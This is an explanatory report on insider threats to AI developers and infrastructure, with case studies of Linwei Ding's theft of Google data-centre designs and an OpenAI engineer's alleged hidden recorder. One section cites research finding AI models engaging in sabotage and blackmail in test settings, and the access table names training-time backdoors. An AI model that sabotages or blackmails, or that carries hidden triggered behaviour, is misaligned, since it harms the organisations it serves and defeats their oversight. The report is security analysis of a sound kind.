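# Insider threats to AI infrastructure: espionage, sabotage and preparation for cyberattack by people with authorised access

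## Insiders, AI infrastructure and the harm that authorised access allows

An insider threat is the danger that someone an organisation trusts with access to its buildings, computers or secrets will use that access to harm it. US counterintelligence officials trace their country's examples back to Benedict Arnold, the general who changed sides during the War of Independence. The problem is now acute for companies that develop artificial intelligence, because their most valuable property is files that a person can copy and methods that a person can remember. Operators of power, water and transport services also face it, and some of them now rely on AI systems in their daily work.

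Organisations tend to defend themselves better against strangers than against their own staff. *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, argues that even where protection against remote attack works very well, an adversary may find an insider the most practical way in. If this is right, each improvement in the outer defences makes insiders more valuable to an attacker. Showing that insiders cause more breaches than hackers would require breach statistics.

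### Who counts as an insider

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American operators of essential services on security, provides a definition that is a common starting point. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use "authorized access, intentionally or unintentionally, to do harm" to an organisation's mission, people, premises, information, equipment or networks.

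The first element, the insider, can be defined very broadly. CISA includes anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, vendors and repair people with badges, and people who merely know the company's prices or strategy. *Malicious Insider Risk* (2025), a fact sheet for infrastructure operators from Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, adds visitors. If knowledge alone were enough, a retired employee who remembers the layout of a control room would qualify. It is more useful here to define an insider more narrowly, as a person to whom the organisation has given access, including a former member of staff whose access nobody removed.

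Authorised access is access that the organisation granted, such as a badge, an account or permission to open a folder. Having it does not mean that everything the person does with it is authorised. A researcher who is allowed to read her employer's training code still has authorised access to it when she copies it for a competitor. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre warns that insiders may try to go beyond the areas they have permission for, and that a legitimate account on one system can provide a path to others as office and industrial networks become more connected.

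The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) did not include unintentional harm in its definition of an insider until May 2023. Before then, it defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now counts everyone with access as an insider. NPSA made the change because its research had indicated that people with no bad intention can cause harm directly, and a quick literature review had found that most definitions were based on access. The old wording had also left it with a single term for both the whole workforce and the few dangerous people in it. NPSA now defines an "insider threat" as an insider, or group of insiders, who intends to cause harm or is likely to.

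There is a good practical case for a broad definition of insider incidents that includes accidents, because an organisation loses control of a file whether someone steals it or sends it to the wrong address. But a count based on this definition groups spies with people who mistyped an email address, so readers need to know which definition any such figure uses.

### How insiders come to do harm

*Secure your team*, from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), classifies insiders more finely, along a spectrum of intent from unwitting through influenced to deliberate.

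Some insiders cause harm deliberately, having joined honestly and later decided, without prompting, to misuse their access. This seems to be the usual history. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that in the vast majority of documented cases, the insider was not a threat at first but became one over time. CISA mentions people who want revenge after a dismissal or a missed promotion. Checks made at hiring cannot detect intentions that form later.

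Other insiders act because someone outside the organisation has pressured or enticed them. NZSIS distinguishes coerced insiders, such as an employee whose family a criminal has threatened, from incentivised ones, such as an employee who takes money to let a stranger into a computer system. CISA uses the term "collusive" when insiders work with an outside party. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that foreign intelligence services gather large sets of data about workforces to identify people they might exploit.

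A planted insider ("seeded" in New Zealand's terminology) takes the job in order to exploit it. NZSIS blurs the category slightly, since its example includes a foreign state co-opting somebody already inside, which sounds like recruitment. For defence, the test is whether the person already had this intention when hired, because only then could vetting have found it. An applicant who gets a remote job under a false identity is also a planted insider, because the employer granted the access, even though it was deceived.

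Careless insiders mean no harm. Some are tricked, for example by a fake pass at the door, and some do not notice that a door failed to lock behind them. Others knowingly break a rule for an innocent reason, such as sending sensitive work to a personal email account to finish it at home. AI tools have created a new form of this carelessness. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025) cites a global study in which about half of the Australians surveyed admitted uploading sensitive company data to publicly accessible AI tools.

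An outsider who logs in with stolen credentials can look like an employee to a monitoring system, but is not an insider because the organisation never gave them access. The distinction matters because the remedies differ: a stronger login check may stop a password thief, but not a person who is entitled to log in. Microsoft, drawing on its own investigations, calls identity the dominant route into critical infrastructure. In April 2025, attackers deceived an offshore service provider to the British retailer Marks & Spencer and obtained the login details of employees with access to its operational systems. A ransomware attack followed, and the company and its suppliers had to process orders by hand for several weeks. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre puts the cost in the hundreds of millions. One incident can involve both outsiders and insiders, as this one did, since whoever fell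 for the deception was an unwitting insider.

### Two meanings of AI infrastructure

In its first sense, AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, networks, code, training data and model weights that developers use to build and run AI. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model has learned and that determine how it responds. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's "core intelligence". It summarises a report that Irregular's chief executive wrote with researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a long computation in which large numbers of chips adjust them step by step to make the model's output fit the training data better. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's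 permission or monitoring.

A system prompt is text that the company operating a model places before a user's conversation to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. Editing it does not alter the weights or require a new training run, so someone with permission to do so can quickly change how a public service behaves.

Know-how is harder to protect than any of these. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas the methods behind them are in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. These methods are very valuable. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Experts consulted for the report rated approaches through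 people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Their rating is a judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it is consistent with the fact that some of these ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

The second sense covers AI systems used in critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would seriously harm a country. Many of these services depend on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. An AI tool that advises the people in charge of that equipment, or acts for them, becomes part of the service. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre is concerned that operators who rely on such tools will lose the skills to cope when the tools fail. This loss would presumably also help a saboteur, because fewer colleagues could recognise a wrong recommendation.

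Both senses apply to data centres. The Australian fact sheet lists data storage, power inputs, cooling, fuel storage and cabling among the likely targets of a malicious insider, and a data centre has all of them.

### Who can reach what

Access varies by employer, so the entries below describe what each job plausibly allows unless the employer restricts it. Employers can do so through least privilege, which limits people to the access their current task requires, and the two-person rule, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions.

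| Role | Could copy | Could alter | Could prepare for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Code, experimental results, methods, sometimes weights | Training code, training data, test results | A backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Infrastructure engineer | Stored weights, access keys, network plans | Training jobs, permissions, system prompts, logs | Spare accounts or a hidden remote connection |
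| Data-centre technician | Data on discarded or faulty drives, site layouts | Servers, cabling, power, cooling | A device left attached to a machine |
| Cloud or equipment supplier | Weights and data held on its machines | Hardware, built-in software, updates | Access through an update or a maintenance link |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract opens, including documents kept afterwards | Systems under repair or development | An account that nobody closes when the contract ends |
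| Control-room operator | Procedures, plant diagrams, alarm settings | Equipment settings, responses to an AI tool's advice | A changed setting that matters only in an emergency |

The technician's row may surprise readers who think of AI security as a matter of software. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of RAND's work on model weights by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists electronic waste and the placement of portable devices among the physical routes to the weights. It also lists vendors' access to critical systems, bribes and extortion.

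Suppliers can have access to a developer's most sensitive assets. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement describes the arrangements at that time, but it shows that a developer can trust another company with its weights even though it neither hires nor supervises that company's staff.

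Contractors often receive the same privileged access as employees, but their induction and security training vary, according to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre. *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013), from the US Department of Homeland Security, noted that outsourcing blurs the line between insiders and external adversaries. The Australian list of critical workers also includes less obvious people such as board members and procurement staff. Procurement staff can decide what goes into a server even if they never touch one.

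### Espionage, sabotage and pre-positioning

CISA defines espionage as covert or illicit spying to obtain confidential information for military, political, strategic or financial advantage. An example is a researcher who photographs an unpublished training method and passes it to a foreign competitor. NZSIS distinguishes espionage for a state, espionage for a company and the theft of intellectual property for one's own use, for example to take to the next job. All three can begin with the same act of copying, so an employer who discovers a download will often not know whom the copy was for.

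Sabotage is deliberate harm to an organisation's physical or digital infrastructure. For example, a technician might shut off the cooling to a server hall so that the machines overheat or stop. CISA's definition also includes less obvious acts, such as deliberately failing to follow maintenance procedures. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre says physical control systems are sometimes poorly prepared for insiders because operators focus on monitoring the digital networks.

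Pre-positioning means placing access, code or equipment in a system now so that somebody can disrupt it later. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre uses the term mainly for attackers who secretly embed code to keep long-term access, but it also writes of "pre-positioned cyber or personnel threats", so a person can be pre-positioned too. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, guidance from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, refers to employees in several infrastructure sectors who used USB sticks to install malware on their employers' systems, which then contacted an outside attacker.

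The motive for waiting is leverage. According to the US counterintelligence strategy, as quoted by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, foreign services probably aim to influence or coerce American decision makers in a crisis by holding infrastructure at risk. Pre-positioning is the hardest of the three harms to establish because nothing has broken when it is discovered, and the same hidden connection could be used to steal documents this year and stop a pump the next. Investigators therefore have to infer the purpose from where the connection leads. A connection into a system that controls a turbine but holds no useful secrets suggests disruption. CISA has no separate entry for pre-positioning, although its description of intentional cyber threats includes using access to "further an attack plan".

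### Whether an AI system can be an insider

Some researchers would extend the term to AI systems that have the kind of access staff have. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust, and suggest that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, go further and call the risk from AI models in government "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. They note that most official definitions refer to a person, so existing programmes may miss AI models. Their evidence includes sabotage and blackmail by models in research settings, though they concede that such behaviour does not necessarily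 carry over to ordinary use. The argument is strongest under definitions like CISA's, which require only authorised access and harm, so nobody has to decide whether a model intends anything. It is weaker under Martin and Mercer's definition, because betrayal normally implies intent. Much insider-risk practice also assumes a human being whose past can be vetted, whose grievances can be noticed and who can be prosecuted, although both groups argue that screening and monitoring have equivalents for machines. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre classes AI agents under unexpected system behaviour and reserves the insider category for people. This report also uses "insider" only for people.

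## Theft of AI data-centre designs at Google (2022–2026)

In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying internal documents about the company's AI data centres to a personal account. He continued for about a year, while he negotiated a job in China and then set up his own company there. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trial judge threw out the espionage counts in August, leaving only the trade-secret convictions. Both sides are appealing.

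Evidence in the case about Google's security arrangements shows that the company's systems recorded far more than its staff noticed.

### Ding's job and Google's controls

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that lets graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the hardware and the software that manages it. According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, he also worked on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself. He took many notes from his first day, and he got into the habit of pasting text and screenshots from the company's intranet into a notes application on his work laptop.

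He first messaged a recruiter in China in August 2020, more than a year after he started at Google, and the trial reporting contains no evidence that he took the job to steal. He therefore seems to fit the usual pattern, in which insiders turn against their employer only after being hired.

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) describes Google's defences. The company ran data-loss-prevention software, which monitors for confidential material leaving a network, and logged transfers to storage services such as Google Drive. It also kept badge times and login addresses in one database, so that a login from one place and a badge scan in another would raise an alert. It limited the network access of employees travelling to China and told staff to report remote work from abroad. Prosecutors had reason to present these measures favourably, because American law protects a trade secret only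 if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

### The uploads

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. On 21 May he converted 129 files of notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He uploaded more over the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. The government later claimed that 55 of them contained trade secrets. He uploaded a second large batch in the spring of 2023.

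Using the notes application helped him avoid immediate detection, according to the Justice Department. A monitoring tool that identifies protected files by their label or location would presumably miss a newly created PDF. Google's logs still recorded the transfers, and investigators found them when they searched his network history at the end of December 2023, 19 months after the first upload.

The company had the evidence throughout, and nobody had looked at it. This is understandable, because an alert on every upload to a personal account would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong. But 129 files in a day from an engineer who worked on the company's most advanced chips must be much rarer than a single upload, and a rule based on volume could have flagged them without anyone checking what they contained.

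### Two undisclosed roles in China

Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time). In August, Yuan asked him on WeChat whether he knew Google's internal library and could tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. By then he had uploaded several hundred of the documents.

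Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. Google could have detected the trip if he logged in while he was there. It was much less likely to detect his second job, because he arranged it over WeChat and never disclosed it.

Several Chinese venture investors turned the project down in April 2023. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation. In closing arguments, prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The timing suggests that he used the documents but does not prove it.

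Ding left Rongshu in late April. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, for his own venture, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. In August he uploaded a demonstration video for the application from his Google work computer and made it viewable by anyone with the link. The computer's activity logs recorded a MiraclePlus executive viewing it three days later. Prosecutors said that he also invented an email address for a Google vice-president he had named as a referee, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program to the work laptop the day before the referee was due to take a call. It is unclear whether the call took place.

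MiraclePlus accepted Ding. On 24 November 2023, while still a Google employee, he pitched on stage in Beijing, presenting himself to investors as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. MiraclePlus published a summary of the pitch the next day.

### How Google found out

Google's monitoring caught Ding once, in early December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files to a personal account. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he might be about to leave and take colleagues with him.

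On 8 December a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. It was one in the morning in China, where Ding was raising money. Ding told Fuller that he had no other job and was not looking for one. Ding then signed an affidavit saying he had deleted all the Google information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

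This was the company's best opportunity to discover the earlier uploads, because the search that exposed them three weeks later would have exposed them that day. The delay gave Ding time to download the stolen documents to his own computer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the affidavit. An interview and a signed statement may be a proportionate response to a careless employee, but they do not protect against one who is prepared to lie.

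While Ding was in China that December, another employee also made it appear that he was at work by scanning his access card at the entrance to his building in the United States. Prosecutors said in their opening statement that this colleague was Ding's former intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Google had designed its location alert for roughly this situation, but the alert would have failed if Ding's connection appeared to come from the United States or if he did not log in on those days. A badge reader cannot verify who is holding the card.

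Ding's presentation in Beijing led to his detection. On 29 December, Google's security staff received a tip about it. They suspended his network access and locked his laptop, and only then searched his upload history, according to the indictment as recounted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). They also reviewed entrance footage and saw someone else using his badge. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

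If he had sought investors privately, he might well have been on that flight, unless his resignation alone had prompted someone to read the logs.

### What he took

The documents fell into seven categories of alleged trade secrets. They covered the design of Google's TPU chips and systems, its GPU systems, the software through which chips communicate, a custom network card called SmartNIC, and the cluster management system. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*, prosecutors called the cluster management system the "brain" of the data centres because it assigns tasks to chips and sets their order. None of the categories consisted of model weights.

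Ding's documents concerned the computing system on which a company can train one model after another, whereas a stolen set of weights gives a thief a single model that newer ones will overtake. Building such a system takes more than buying chips. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers have to divide the work among thousands of chips, with connections fast enough that the chips do not sit idle waiting for one another's results. If they succeed, training that would have taken years may take weeks.

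Zhisuan was offering to solve this problem for Chinese customers. The GPU and cluster-management documents were therefore probably more directly useful to Ding than the TPU designs, which mainly help a company that can have its own chips made.

Expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the documents would be. Prosecution experts testified that they would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, a defence expert, accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but said that nobody could use it to copy Google's data-centre technology, as Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. Both sides could be right, since a document can save an engineer months without containing enough detail to build from. There is no actual attempt to use the documents that could settle the question. Although Google lost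 control of its designs, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even that he opened the notes again after uploading them.

### Why the published counts differ

News reports put the size of the same theft at anything from 105 pages to 14,000 files, mostly because the government counted different things at different stages.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
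|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's personal account | First indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files uploaded over the same period, on a later count | Second indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything the government said he transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Trial, January 2026 |
| 105 documents | The part said to contain trade secrets | Trial, January 2026 |
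| 2,425 pages | Pages said to contain trade secrets, often rounded to "more than 2,000" | Trial, January 2026 |

The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* gives the higher count of files. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the two document totals from the trial, and The Wire China reports the exact number of pages.

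Infobae reported that 105 of the 14,000 pages held trade secrets, but 105 is the number of documents. These averaged about 23 pages each if the 2,425 pages are the same material. Bloomberg Government mistakenly referred to 14,000 files, while other reports of the trial give 14,000 pages. On the government's figures, the alleged secrets made up about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages. Prosecutors brought no charges over the rest, which was confidential or personal material. The 66 files of December 2023 are separate from this material.

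### Documents that 160,000 people could open

Ding's lawyers argued that the information he was accused of stealing was not a trade secret. In law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. The lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice. They called the company's labelling system incoherent, mentioning a cartoon marked "Confidential", and said that some of the documents' contents were already public in patents.

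The jury rejected this argument and convicted him on every count. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and a company can meet that standard while leaving sensitive designs open to far more people than need them. The prosecutors said Google restricted the relevant information to employees whose duties related to it, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 people having access. The defence applied that figure to "many" of the documents, so perhaps each side was describing a different part of the collection.

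If the figure is roughly right, Google was not applying least privilege to those documents. When so many employees are entitled to read a file, one more person opening it is no cause for suspicion, and an outside recruiter has many potential recruits.

Tighter permissions might not have stopped Ding, however. He worked on GPUs, TPUs and the technology for linking them, so a strict system would still have let him read much of what he took. The more serious failures were that he could move documents out of the company in bulk, and that an investigator who caught him moving some of them did not check for others. Controls on copying would have been useful regardless of how many people could read the documents.

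### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

American law treats these as separate crimes. For theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of the federal criminal code), prosecutors must prove that the defendant took the secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. The beneficiary can be a rival company or the thief himself. Each count carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

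Economic espionage (section 1831) also requires theft of a trade secret, but the defendant must have intended or known that the offence would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one (an "instrumentality"). The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

Ding argued before trial that the espionage charges could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the statute does not require such sponsorship or coordination, according to Courthouse News, and he was also not persuaded that Ding had to have disclosed the secrets. PYMNTS reported that Chhabria let the charges go to trial after finding what he called an "adequate showing" of intent to benefit foreign government entities.

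The statutory crime is still narrower than espionage as security agencies define it. CISA's definition includes illicit spying for financial advantage, which describes Ding's conduct well. The legal label doesn't matter to a company that wants to protect its designs.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

The government had evidence that Ding sought business with the Chinese state. In the autumn of 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise that he said was willing to invest 10 million yuan in his startup. He listed other state-linked organisations as prospective customers. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote in the application that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

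All of this came months after Ding had uploaded the documents. Chhabria held that the theft was complete by the spring of 2023, so the intention to benefit a government had to exist by then. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's purpose in the spring from his meetings in November. Prosecutors replied that a jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022.

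Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed the crime again when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, by which time his dealings with state bodies were well under way. The judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen to another device could be a new theft. In June he added that the government had never presented the download to the jury in that way, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Ding's own lawyer said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences". The acquittal therefore resulted partly from how they framed the case.

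Chhabria upheld Ding's trade-secret convictions on 29 June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the order. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested an intent, by late 2023, to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

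That last distinction may matter more to future cases than the timing. State-owned companies and local governments are obvious customers for anyone selling AI computing in China. If hoping for their business were enough, almost any theft on behalf of a Chinese startup in this field would count as economic espionage. Otherwise, prosecutors need evidence connecting the state to the copying itself, such as a message sent before an upload that names a government client. Amateurs who copy first and look for customers afterwards will rarely leave such evidence. Adams and Brown (2026), who are practising lawyers, make a related point in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*: a defendant's ineptitude can itself undermine the proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

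In January, the Justice Department announced the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, and CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reported all 14 guilty verdicts. Both were accurate at the time. Ding has had no espionage conviction since 20 August, but all seven of his theft convictions remain.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

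On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, and the defence for three months of home confinement. The judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint quoted from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The sentence was still well below the maximum of ten years on each count. The defence argued that the publicity and the end of Ding's career were deterrent enough. They may be enough to deter an engineer who wants to stay in Silicon Valley, but probably less so one who already has a ticket out of the country.

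On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, which lets the government act against foreign companies without a criminal trial. Officials said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft on or after 5 January 2023, a period that excludes the uploads of 2022. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

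Ding's lawyers had already described Zhisuan as defunct, so the sanctions mainly affect MiraclePlus, an incubator that has backed some of China's most promising startups. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. Prosecutors alleged that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in exchange for capital. Both accounts could be true if the affiliate never provided the capital.

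The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted. Because Chhabria acquitted him after the jury's verdict, an appeals court could restore the espionage convictions without a new trial if it sides with the government.

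## The recorder in OpenAI's conference room (2026)

On 9 October 2026, about five weeks after Ding's sentencing, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Ding had authorised access to the documents he copied, but Alfozan is suspected of recording conversations that his job did not allow him to hear. He has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications. As of late November he was free on a $1 million bond, with a trial set for January 2027. No court has yet tested the account below, most of which comes from prosecutors' filings.

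### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan studied at MIT, has been a legal US resident since 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors say he began preparing by questioning an AI assistant that OpenAI provides to its staff. Between 17 August and 16 September, he asked it where outside partners usually met OpenAI employees and requested a list of the day's meetings in a particular room, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. He also asked about building addresses, calendars and where executives met, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

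Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account belonging to the engineer's wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely operate an audio recorder. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that the account shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own. The complaint does not charge his wife.

Prosecutors say that on about 28 September Alfozan plugged a thumb-sized recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI staff found the device, wrapped in toilet paper, on 30 September. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan nearby on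 several days that month. Gioino counts ten days, while ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) mentions half a dozen occasions. On 28 September he was in the area for more than four hours.

OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, which they removed. He collected the bag from lost property the next day and complained of theft. His list of missing items included cash, headphones and a power bank, but no recorder.

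The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and infant son on a one-way ticket. OpenAI fired him on the day of the arrest.

The company said in its statement that it had used its own AI models to identify the device and the employee who had planted it, but did not explain how. The public evidence is largely camera footage, logs and the contents of a bag, so it is hard to judge how much the models contributed.

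### The recordings and the 160 hours

At the time of the arrest, it was unclear whether the device had captured anything. OpenAI had copied the device's memory card but could not recover or decrypt the files.

Prosecutors reported much stronger evidence on 23 November. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said he had sorted the files by date and renamed them by content, and that he had AI-generated transcripts of some. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, a Bloomberg report, quotes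 the filing at length.

News reports also say that he had more than 160 hours of recordings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* cites the Financial Times for the figure, Dagens PS's *Åklagare* cites the New York Times, and both attribute it to prosecutors. The figure is therefore probably in the filing, but Bloomberg's account doesn't give a number of hours, and the passages it quotes give the number of files and meetings instead.

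It is also unclear what the 160 hours cover. Antena 3 says he made the recordings with the device behind the television. If he installed that device on 28 September and OpenAI found it on the 30th, it could have recorded at most 72 hours. The recordings also date from throughout September, before most of the chatbot questions about building a recorder. He presumably used another device, or an earlier version of the same one, for much of the month. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

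Dozens of hour-long meetings would probably not fill 160 hours either, so the total may include silence or recordings unrelated to OpenAI. Dagens PS says only that investigators found the audio on his computer, which is the safer description.

### Contacts with Saudi officials

Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on the day the camera filmed him behind the television. The royal, whom they have not named, urged him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan agreed but said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. The company had granted him $2.2 million in equity when he joined. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, which cites CNBC, the court filing does not state whether the royal asked him to record anything.

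His questions to the internal assistant are more suggestive. He allegedly looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and asked which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. According to Antena 3, he also repeatedly asked about meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. When officials from the Saudi communications ministry visited OpenAI on 9 September, he tried to find internal messages about the meeting. He had been in touch with people at the ministry in August and September, including the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco.

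Much of this could be innocent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026), Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and he had said he hoped to work in the industry in Saudi Arabia one day. Someone in that position would naturally know Saudi officials and take an interest in his employer's dealings with them.

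The hidden recorder does not show that any Saudi official received a recording, though an interest in Saudi Arabia does not explain why someone would hide one. Prosecutors have left the motive open, writing in October that the engineer might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Evidence that somebody else had opened the files on Dropbox would be far more informative than the messages made public so far.

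### The single charge and the defence

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications and does not mention trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. The offence carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It covers "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept speech, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret or that a foreign government stood to benefit. For now, they can therefore avoid the question of intent on which Ding's espionage convictions failed. They have said further serious charges may follow.

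Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. In a filing of 20 November, his lawyer argued that he had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had cooperated with investigators, including by giving them access to his phone. The defence has also described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3. This is mainly an argument about motive, which matters less to the current charge than to others prosecutors might still bring.

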